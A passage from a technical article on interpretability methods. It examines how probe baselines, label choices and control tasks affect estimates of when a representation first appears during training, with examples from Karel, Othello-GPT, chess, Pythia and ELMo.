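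The adversarial gap was noisy during babbling and often negative. Jin and Rinard attribute this to some sets of programs being easier under one set of meanings than the other. For instance, if the model wrote only move commands, the original robot would travel across the grid, while the adversarial robot would turn on the spot and its position would be trivial to predict. The adversarial meanings also make the robot turn on four of the five commands instead of two, so its direction may be harder to work out even from a perfect list of commands. This may account for some of the final gap. Flip is a fairer comparison in this respect because it keeps the number of turns the same.

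### The corrected date still depends on the probe

The gap to flip shrinks as the probe grows, from 5.9 points to 2.3 and then 1.7. One reason may be that the flipped path on open ground mirrors the original, so a probe that can extract the robot's real state can reflect it to get the flipped one, and a stronger probe will do this better. If so, the gap understates what the network represents, most of all for the strongest probe. A stronger probe should also be better at executing a list of commands under either meaning, which would shrink the gap even if the network represented very little. The final scores fit both explanations.

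If each gap grew linearly from zero at 75% of training to its final value at 100%, a threshold of 1.5 points would put the onset at 81% of training for the linear probe, 91% for the one-layer MLP and 97% for the two-layer MLP. With a threshold of 2 points, the two-layer MLP would have no onset. The stronger probes give later dates in this example because of the correction. Without it, a stronger probe tends to give an earlier date.

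Setting the threshold at half of each probe's final gap would put all three onsets at 87.5%, but noise would then be a problem. If a probe's score varied across refits with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the scores of two independently fitted probes would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, almost as large as the two-layer MLP's final gap.

Jin and Rinard also ran a harder test in which the gap nearly vanished. They replaced the five result grids with empty ones and fed the model the random programs behind the test specifications, instead of letting it write its own. The final gap to flip was 0.4 points for the linear probe, 0.1 for the one-layer MLP and 0.2 for the two-layer MLP. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's gap still closely followed the model's share of correct programs (*R*² = 0.93), but the MLPs' gaps did not (*R*² = 0.05 and 0.28).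 The adversarial gaps stayed between 7.0 and 12.5 points and followed the share of correct programs for every probe. In this setting, a researcher using a strong probe may or may not find an onset, depending on which altered meaning they subtract.

### Scores before any training

A control that alters meanings requires a world whose rules the researcher can change, whereas a step-0 baseline requires only the untrained network. Researchers used baselines from untrained networks before they routinely probed checkpoints.

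*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares several trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, with an untrained one. The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units that predicted either a word's part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 finer labels for the word's role in the sentence. When the probe was trained on all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags.

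Zhang and Bowman then cut the probe's training data to 1%. The best trained model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, but the untrained network fell below every trained model and even below a table that gives each word its most common tag, which scored 62.3% on supertags with that much data. They suspected that the probe, given enough examples, recovered the neighbouring words from the activations and memorised which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from the activations, and these probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

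They compared finished models and did not date when representations appeared, but their result is relevant to dating. With all the probe's training data, a curve for parts of speech could rise by only about 3 points between the untrained network and the best model. Liu and colleagues later had the same problem with MLP probes on RoBERTa. Training the probe on less data leaves more room for a rise without changing the probe's form.

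Linear probes can have the same problem. In October 2026, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, reported linear probes on checkpoints of Pythia models, together with their step-0 scores. These are the accuracies for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where guessing gives 0.50:

| What the probe predicts | Step 0 | End of training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural subject, simple sentences | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
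| The same, across a phrase with another noun | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| The same, with a relative clause | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Whether a stated comparison is true | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the last four rows all have their onset at step 0. An untrained network can't compare 64 with 84, so the probe must be making the comparison. He et al. think the probe learns a value for each number token. Their prompts use only the numbers from 2 to 99. If a linear probe can read from the activations which number came first and which came second, it can assign each number *n* a value *v*(*n*) and compute *v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*), whose sign gives the answer. This difference is a sum of separate contributions from the two inputs, so a linear probe can compute it,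 unlike the product of two signs.

Held-out testing didn't prevent this. For this model, He and colleagues kept both orders of a pair, such as (64, 84) and (84, 64), on the same side of the split, but the same number could appear in both training and test pairs. A probe could therefore learn a value for 64 in training and use it on a test pair. Holding out every pair that contains a given number would be a stricter test. The shuffled-label control didn't reveal the problem either, since its scores were below 0.56 on the same tasks.

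In another part of the study, He and colleagues built the step-0 score into the onset rule. They probed Pythia's readout, the table of weights that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token, for 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. They counted a category as decodable once its accuracy (averaged over members and non-members) stayed at or above a threshold for three checkpoints in a row. The threshold was 0.55 or the category's own step-0 score plus 0.05, whichever was higher. In the 160-million-parameter model, all 35 categories passed by step 1,000. For the greater of two numbers, the same rule would require an accuracy of 0.91, which an untrained network doesn't reach.

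### When the probing data change with the checkpoint

The easy labels in Jin and Rinard's babbling phase come from a separate problem. Their probing data were programs the model had just written, so the inputs, the labels and the difficulty of the task all changed from one snapshot to the next.

In some studies this is hard to avoid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied when a neural network agent began to represent plans as it learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, one linear probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so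 nobody can fix them in advance.

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, the agent played 1,000 games to train new probes and 500 to test them. The data sets also differed in size, because the agent's behaviour changed. The probes' scores rose mostly near the start of training, but better play could account for some of the rise. No representation can accurately predict the path of an agent that wanders aimlessly, whereas a competent agent takes routes that the board largely determines, so its path is easier to predict from any record of the board.

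One way to measure this effect is to fit the same probe to the board itself, as Bush and colleagues did for the fully trained agent. They scored probes by macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each class and then averages over the classes, so that the very common answer "never" doesn't dominate. For the agent's own movements, a probe on one square of the board scored about 0.23, against 0.85 for a probe on the matching activations in the last layer. With a three-by-three patch as input, the scores were 0.46 and 0.90. The larger input doubled the board probe's score but barely raised the activation probe's, which is good evidence that the finished agent represents its plans. The curves over training include only the probes on activations, so they don't show how much of the early rise came from more predictable games.

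The score can also change when the labels become more or less common. Suppose a probe finds 80% of the squares in some class and wrongly includes 2% of the others. If the class covers 10% of squares, the probe's F1 is 0.81. If the class covers 2%, the F1 is 0.58, even though the probe is just as good at telling the squares apart. The score could therefore change during training just because the agent starts to push boxes more often.

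Using the same inputs at every snapshot, where possible, removes the problem but may change what the probe measures. Jin and Rinard also computed scores with a fixed set of programs. Until the last phase, the linear probe did better on these than on the model's own programs. By the end of training, all three probes did better on the model's own programs, and the difference grew as more of those programs became correct. This is probably because the activations partly encode the command the model is about to choose, which helps the probe less when the next command comes from a program the model didn't write. A curve from the model's own programs will therefore rise more during the last phase than one from fixed programs.

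### When subtracting a step-0 score is misleading

Subtracting a step-0 score lowers every point on the curve by the same amount. This can change the date under a threshold rule, but it can't move the steepest rise or remove a false peak in the middle of training, such as the one during babbling. Subtracting the flip score can remove such a peak, because Jin and Rinard recomputed that score at every snapshot.

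Subtracting the score at step 0 assumes that the probe contributes as much by itself later in training as it did then, and that the trained network's contribution is added to that. Zhang and Bowman's results are evidence against this. Their untrained network preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than the trained ones did, so the probe could memorise more before training than after it. Suppose a probe scores 90% on an untrained network by memorising word combinations, and 93% on a trained network that separates the categories clearly. The difference is 3 points, even though the second score may involve almost no memorisation. Drastically cutting the probe's training data, as they did, would help to distinguish the two cases.

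A rule that requires a gain of 0.20 over step 0 would find no onset for the last three tasks in the Pythia table, although the probes end at 0.99 or 1.00. Dividing the gain by the distance between the step-0 score and 1 makes the tasks easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise when that distance is small. A step-0 score below chance inflates the gain. Agreement across a phrase starts at 0.43, so its gain of 0.57 is larger than the distance from chance to a perfect score. He and colleagues require a score of at least 0.55, which protects against dates based on such a start.

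Some errors appear only after training has begun, so a step-0 baseline misses them. In the study of word categories, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". In an untrained readout these variants have unrelated random weights, so a probe cannot use the overlap. Training makes their weights similar, and the probe can then recognise a test word by its variant. With the original split, one category, nouns for relations, had passed He and colleagues' onset rule by step 1,000, even after the correction for step 0. When they kept all variants on the same side of the split, the category stayed at 0.500 at every checkpoint.

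If the probing data change between checkpoints, the baseline has to change with them. An untrained Karel model's score on its own programs is a poor measure of how hard the programs at step 40,000 are. A better baseline would run the untrained network on the later model's programs, with the later labels, and fit the same probe. In the phase with only pickMarker, this baseline would also be high, so most of the false signal should cancel. Similarly, for Sokoban, one could run the untrained agent on boards from the later agent's games.

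Subtracting the step-0 score matters least when the probe starts near chance on fixed data. He et al. used tasks that started within 0.1 of chance to argue that the models had learned the information during training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the probe for simple subject agreement went from 0.60 at step 0 to 0.93 at step 512. A probe for whether a sentence calls for "herself" or "himself" also started at 0.60, but reached only 0.63 by step 512 and 0.85 by step 2,000. Because both probes started at the same score, subtracting it doesn't change their order.

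## How a weak probe gives a date that is too late

Researchers usually guard against dates that are too early by using a linear probe, which can compute less by itself than an MLP. But a linear probe can also miss a representation that is already there, which makes the date too late. In Othello-GPT, linear probes with sensible labels found very little of the board, although other linear probes could read it almost perfectly.

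### Two sets of labels for one board

Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty, and fitted linear and MLP probes to each of the network's eight layers. They compared an untrained network, one trained on about 110,000 championship games, and one trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. These are the probes' error rates in per cent, from the best layer to the worst:

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
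|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Random legal games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

On the network trained with random games, the best linear probe misclassified one square in five, while the best MLP probe misclassified fewer than one in fifty. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". They also showed that the network used this representation, by changing the activations until the MLP probe's output switched to a disc of the other colour and then comparing the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it.

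Eleven months later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) fitted linear probes to the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In the best layer, accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for linear probes with colour labels. Adding the new probe's vectors to the activations changed the network's moves as intended, with 0.10 errors per position.

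The network itself seems to use these relative labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues used small decision trees to predict the activity of individual neurons from the status of each square (mine, yours or empty), the last move and the discs it flipped. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

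Relative labels also suit the task, because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, and the rules for placing a disc are the same for both colours.

### Why colour defeats a linear probe

Let *m* be +1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and let *p* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour is then *c* = *m* × *p*, where +1 means black. As in the earlier example of two signs, a linear probe can't compute this product, even if the activations contain both *m* and *p* in separate directions. A direction for "mine" indicates black on half the turns and white on the other half.

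Relabelling doesn't affect empty squares. Li and colleagues note that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe can find the empty squares and then has to guess the colours of the rest. In a 60-move game, 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average, or 47%. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be right 73.4% of the time. (Li and colleagues give 53% as the accuracy of always answering "empty", but by this count that is the error rate.) The 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues report for colour labels is barely higher. The best linear score from Li and colleagues, 79.6%, could reflect some information about colour, but not much.

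A researcher who doesn't know the right labels can still avoid the problem by fitting one probe on black's turns and another on white's. Because *p* is constant within each set, the colour equals *m* in one set and −*m* in the other, and a linear probe can read it in both.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, split the probes this way for chess. The networks learned to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. The probe classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gave 13 options. Accuracy was 99.6% for a 16-layer network and 99.1% for an 8-layer one, against about 75% for untrained networks of the same sizes. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess models had worked only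 with "mine" and "yours", not with white and black.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A linear probe score of 75% for colour looks like partial success. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) tested how much of such a score a simple description of the input could explain.

The method compares a probe's score with two reference points. Let *T* be the property to predict, *I* the full input, and *O* a restricted description of that input. The floor is the largest share of the variance in *T* that any predictor could explain from *O*:

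ρ²(*O*) = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

The ceiling, ρ²(*I*), is the same quantity for the full input, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. If a probe on the activations explains a share *R*² of the variance, its share of the headroom is

*U* = (*R*² − ρ²(*O*)) / (ρ²(*I*) − ρ²(*O*))

A probe with *U* = 0 does no better than the restricted description, and one with *U* = 1 extracts everything the input determines. For Othello, Garg used accuracy in place of *R*², with a ceiling of exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

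The restricted description contained the move number, the square's position, whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how long ago. It amounts to a board on which discs never flip. The best of several models fitted to this description set the floor. Garg then fitted new probes to the Othello-GPT of Li and colleagues, using 1,000 random games:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
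|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Nonlinear | 0.985 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for colour scored below the floor, so a record of where each player had placed discs is enough to explain its accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair because the floor came from a more flexible model than the probe, but the floor with a linear model is 0.762, still higher than the probe's score. Garg also tested whether adding the activations to the placement record improved a linear probe. Its accuracy fell by 0.001 for colour and rose by 0.180 for mine and theirs.

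About 46% of the squares in Garg's data were empty. If the linear colour probe recognised all of them, it classified only 53% of the discs correctly, hardly better than chance.

The nonlinear colour probe also scores well below the 98.3% that Li and colleagues reached with an MLP. Garg fitted the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study. With colour labels, the probe has to learn from those examples how to combine *m* and *p*. The same amount of data was enough to reach 0.985 with relative labels, which don't require the probe to learn this combination. Even with this nonlinear probe, a threshold of 0.90 would give no onset for colour, although the finished network represents the board almost perfectly.

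A floor like this is useful for dating because it depends only on the inputs and labels, so with fixed probing data it is the same at every checkpoint. It is also stricter here than a step-0 baseline. Suppose that early in training a network learned only to record who had placed each disc. A probe's accuracy could then climb from about 73% to 80% before the network tracked any flips. Under a rule that requires accuracy clearly above the floor, this rise would not count as the onset of the board representation.

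The result depends on the description chosen. A description with only the move number and the square's position gives a floor of 0.62 for colour, and the linear probe appears to recover a third of the headroom above that. Garg notes that a description that included guesses about flips would raise the floor above 0.80.

### What an MLP can compute from untrained activations

The opposite worry is that a strong probe computes the board itself. The untrained network's scores in the first table can be used to check this. In each layer, the MLP was only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe. The MLP's best accuracy was 74.6%, close to the 73.4% expected from recognising empty squares and guessing the colours.

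These MLPs did not learn to replay the game from the information about the moves that an untrained network preserves, so most of the rise from 74.6% to 98.3% must come from changes that training made to the network. By contrast, some of the MLP probes for grammar that Liu and colleagues tried scored close to their maximum on random weights. How much a strong probe distorts a date depends on how hard the property is to compute from the input.

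The step-0 score shows only what the MLP can do with activations that contain little more than the moves, so the probe could still be helping later in training. On the finished network, an MLP trained on colour labels can do the last step itself, by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. On a half-trained network, it might complete several steps. The MLP can therefore give a date earlier than when the network first represents the property explicitly.

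The same table shows how labels could affect an onset. With colour labels, both probes reach a threshold of 0.70 at step 0. The MLP reaches a threshold of 0.80 at some point during training, but the linear probe never does. The linear probe's best score rises by only about 6 points over training, compared with about 24 for the MLP. Any linear onset would have to fall within that small rise, where noise can easily move it.

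### Three explanations for a late linear onset

Suppose a linear colour probe passes its threshold late in training. The information may have become usable only then, or the network may have held it earlier in a nonlinear form and later changed to a linear one. The labels may also have been wrong, so that the probe missed a linear representation and its score rose later for another reason, such as the network starting to represent colour as well.

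Two more probes can help to separate these explanations. One is an MLP with the same labels, and the other is a pair of linear probes, fitted separately on black's and white's turns. Before the late onset, their scores should look like this:

| Explanation | MLP | Separate linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| The information became usable late | Low | Low |
| The format changed from nonlinear to linear | High | Low |
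| The labels were wrong | High | High |

"High" here means well above the same probe's score on the untrained network. This comparison also matters for the separate probes, because together they have twice as many weights as one probe and each has half the data.

A stricter test of the labels is to train a colour probe on black's turns and apply it unchanged to white's. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out what to expect. They consider a two-way concept that appears in two contexts, such as a shape that can be red or blue. In each context, the difference between the average activations for the two shapes gives a direction. They call the cosine of the angle between the two directions α. If the probe's scores in the new context are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the averages there are a distance *d* apart, a probe from one context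 errs in the other at a rate of about

Φ(−α*d* / 2σ)

with Φ as before. The formula assumes that the researcher centres the scores in the new context. If *d*/2σ is 2, the error rate is 2% when α is 1, 50% when it is 0, and 98% when it is −1.

In Othello, colour is the concept and the turn is the context. If the network represents colour itself, α is close to 1. If it represents only whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, the direction for black reverses each turn and α is −1. The transferred probe would then be wrong about nearly every disc, which is much more informative than a score at chance. Reversing its answers on white's turns would make it accurate without adding capacity.

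The format of a representation can also change during training. Yang and colleagues derived exactly how α changes in a simple linear network. They split the activations into a part that depends on the concept alone and a part that depends on the product of concept and context. If ν is the strength of the product part divided by that of the concept part, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The two parts can grow at different rates, so α can change throughout training. In an image-recognition network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, α did not move steadily in one direction, and it levelled off well below 1. A linear probe that has to work in both contexts could therefore improve or get worse while the network keeps the same information.

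The hardest distinction is between a nonlinear format and wrong labels, because either can produce a low linear score with a high MLP score. Othello-GPT looked like a clear case of a nonlinear representation until Nanda and colleagues tried relative labels. Splitting the data by turn can tell the two explanations apart, but only if the researcher suspects that the turn matters.

### Evidence from checkpoints

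All the Othello and chess scores above come from finished or untrained networks, so they don't show when the board representation appeared during training. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) showed that linear probes on Othello-GPT can tell legal moves from illegal ones, but it also used only the finished network.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes throughout training and plotted how well they predicted human chess concepts at each layer and stage. Because AlphaZero has the board and the rules built in, these curves show when it acquired chess concepts, but can't show when a network learns to infer a board it is never given.

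Another chess study, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), followed a network's predicted moves during training. The network first learned to move its own side's pieces, then to produce one legal move, and later to give all the legal moves a high probability. This order is consistent with the network distinguishing its own pieces from its opponent's early in training, but the study measured behaviour, which can be a poor guide to what a network represents. For example, in the second half of Othello games, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are left.

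The closest comparison over training is in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), though for a different task. It trained linear and nonlinear maps to locate the variables of an algorithm in a network's activations, and scored each map by whether replacing a variable's value changed the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, so their scores would not help date when the representation appeared. The linear maps' scores followed the network's accuracy more closely. The paper gives no formal justification for concluding from this that the network represented the variables linearly, though the result might suggest it. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, a sign that they too had learned part of the task.

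### A representation that an MLP also misses

Some representations are nonlinear no matter which labels are used. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. A GRU reads one symbol at a time, and its only memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last symbol, that state has to contain everything the network needs to repeat the sequence.

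The smallest networks marked each symbol's position by the size of its vector. In Csordás and colleagues' simplified version, the sequence A, B, C is stored as the vector sum A + 0.4B + 0.16C. The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives A back as input and subtracts it, which leaves B as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove each layer to reach the next. The vector for B points in the same direction whether B comes second or fifth, so no fixed direction corresponds to "the second symbol is B".

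They trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final state. The onion probe removes one symbol at a time, as the network does, while the linear and MLP probes predict all the positions at once. These are the accuracies:

| Size of hidden state | Network on the task | Linear | MLP | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
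| 128 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The small size of the state doesn't explain the failures. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of size 64 without feeding their outputs back to them. These networks couldn't peel off layers, so they learned another solution, on which linear probes scored 0.89 and MLPs 0.95.

If checkpoints of the original size-64 network followed the same pattern, the linear and MLP curves would both stay near zero while the network learned to repeat almost every sequence. A reader using the table of explanations above would conclude that the information was not yet usable, although the network was using it throughout. The network's accuracy would show that this conclusion was wrong, because the network can't repeat a sequence that its state doesn't contain. The onion probe would find the information,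 but it couldn't date a change of format because it also works on the large networks, where Csordás and colleagues found that each position has its own linear subspace.

This case is limited because the networks are small, the task only requires reading the symbols in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers. Still, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists it among the counterexamples to the claim that networks represent everything linearly, along with the circular arrangement in which some language models represent the days of the week. The survey also warns that evidence of linearity for one feature doesn't establish it for another.

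*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail on a linear representation even with the right labels. This can happen under superposition, when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, and a probe for one feature also picks up interference from the others. If the interference decreased during training, a linear probe could give a late onset even though the feature's format had not changed.

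## Control tasks and selectivity as a way to date onset

A linear probe can miss a representation, so researchers sometimes need an MLP probe, but an MLP can also learn more of the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on a control task that it can solve only by memorising. They did this for finished networks, but repeating the measurement at every checkpoint gives a corrected curve that can be used to date when the representation appears.

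### A random label for every word

The real task was part-of-speech tagging. The probe had to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one random tag and used it for every occurrence. "Run" might be labelled an adjective throughout, whether a sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. They drew the tags in proportion to how often they occur in the real task, so that both tasks have a similar mix of tags.

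Activations that encode grammar perfectly don't help a probe predict control-task labels. The probe has to identify each word and output the tag it memorised for that word. It can't do this for words missing from its training data, so its highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

A control task has to give each word one random label and keep it for every occurrence of that word. If each occurrence had its own random label, nothing a probe learned from the training sentences would apply to the test sentences, and every probe would score at chance however much it could memorise.

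Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP is 21.6 points better at memorising the control labels.

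This 26-point gap doesn't measure how much of the linear probe's score comes from the network, because memorising each word's most common tag also works well for real tagging, and the two tasks can differ in difficulty. Hewitt and Liang built another control for the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. Selectivity can be negative because three fixed rules can be easier to learn than grammar. It is therefore most useful for comparing probes, layers or checkpoints on the same pair of tasks.

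### Which restrictions make a probe selective

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to reduce a probe's capacity. These are some of the part-of-speech results, in per cent:

| Probe | Restriction | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | None (1,000 hidden units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
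| MLP | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A linear probe of rank 10 has to compute all 45 tag scores from the same ten weighted sums. Restricting the linear probe this way, or the MLP to ten units, barely lowered accuracy on the real task but considerably lowered it on the control task. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, though it hurt accuracy on grammatical dependencies. At some strengths, a penalty on large weights raised selectivity on both tasks, especially dependencies, where the MLP's selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech.

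Dropout was the most popular restriction at the time, but it did not make the part-of-speech MLPs more selective. Researchers mostly use it to narrow the gap between training and test scores, and memorising word labels doesn't create such a gap because the same words appear in both the training and test data. Dropout did help some simpler probes. For dependencies, it raised the selectivity of a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single table of weights, from 6.6 to 16.7.

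One objection to control tasks is that a high control score shows only that a probe can memorise, not that it solved the real task by memorising. Results from restricted probes partly answer this. Reducing the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control score by 12.2 points but its real score by only 0.1, so the real task didn't need the extra capacity.

The MLP probe's extra capacity can also change which mistakes it makes. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects plural endings and proper nouns separately and then combines them. If the network encoded both features at some checkpoint but not their combination, an MLP probe could make the combination seem to appear too early.

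A researcher dating a representation has to keep the same restriction on the probe at every checkpoint, even if a different restriction would make the probe more selective at some of them.

### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with each other and with an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input:

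| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, makes individual words easier to recognise, and that probes use a word's identity to guess its tag. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

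The untrained network is the closest thing here to an early checkpoint. Between it and the second layer, the linear probe's tagging accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, while its selectivity rises by 10.8, almost entirely because the control score falls. With the MLP, tagging accuracy falls by 0.1 while selectivity rises by 7.2. A date based on selectivity could therefore mark when individual words became harder to recognise, even if tagging accuracy hardly changed.

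### Applying the onset rule to selectivity

To date a representation this way, the researcher draws the control labels once, then fits two probes at each checkpoint, one to the real labels and one to the control labels. Both probes have the same form, training examples and fitting procedure. The researcher then applies the onset rule to the difference between their held-out scores, *S*ₜ = *A*ₜ − *C*ₜ, where *A*ₜ is the score on the real labels at step *t* and *C*ₜ is the score on the control labels.

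The control labels should stay the same across checkpoints. Some random assignments are easier to learn than others, so drawing a new one at each checkpoint would add variation to the selectivity curve. Repeating the procedure with several assignments shows how much the onset date depends on the assignment. Averaging several fits at each checkpoint makes the difference between real and control accuracy less noisy. With three real and three control fits, the standard deviation of this difference is 0.82 times that of a single fit's accuracy, if the errors are independent.

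If the control score is constant during training, subtracting it from the real score doesn't change when the steepest rise occurs, just as subtracting the step-0 score doesn't. Under a fixed selectivity threshold, subtracting it only raises the real score required. With a control score of 0.60, for instance, a selectivity of 0.10 requires a real score of 0.70.

A rule based on a share of the final value is more sensitive. The invented curve in the first section ended at 0.94 and first reached 95% of that at step 16,000. If the control score were 0.60 throughout, the final selectivity would be 0.34, and 95% of that would be 0.323. To meet that threshold, the real score would have to reach 0.923, which happens only at step 64,000.

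The main hazard is a control score that changes during training. Here is another invented example, in per cent:

| Step | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 57 | 23 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 47 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 41 | 39 |
| 16,000 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Selectivity doubles, although the probe never gets better at the real task. A threshold of 30 puts the onset at step 4,000, as does the end of the interval with the steepest rise. Taking the first step with 95% of the final selectivity puts it at step 8,000. All three rules therefore give a plausible onset date even though decoding did not improve.

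The network did change by step 16,000, and the change may be important. The probe can memorise less, so it may be getting its 80% from a representation of the property instead of from individual words. Hewitt and Liang make this argument about ELMo's second layer and the untrained network. But the probe may never have relied on memorisation, even when it could. The control score could also have fallen because the activations collapsed into fewer dimensions, as in Billa's small transformers, which would lower the probe's capacity.

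Testing the real probe on words absent from its training data would help decide between these explanations. If its accuracy on new words rose from 35% to 75% while its overall accuracy stayed at 80%, the network would have started to group words by the property. If its accuracy on new words stayed the same, the only change would be the drop in the control score.

Selectivity can also miss a real onset. Suppose the score rises from 60 to 80 on the real task and from 40 to 60 on the control task. Selectivity stays at 20, so it shows no onset. That may be right if the activations simply became easier to fit, but wrong if the network learned the property and separately made individual words easier to recognise. A date based on selectivity is therefore hard to interpret without the score curves for both tasks.

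### Twelve concepts in Pythia

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues applied this method to two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026). They used 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000, most about twice as far into training as the one before. At each layer and checkpoint, they fitted linear probes for 12 concepts. Four were grammatical: a word's part of speech, the type of its grammatical relation, its distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the syntax tree. Three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person, a place or an organisation. The other five were frequency statistics for words and short sequences.

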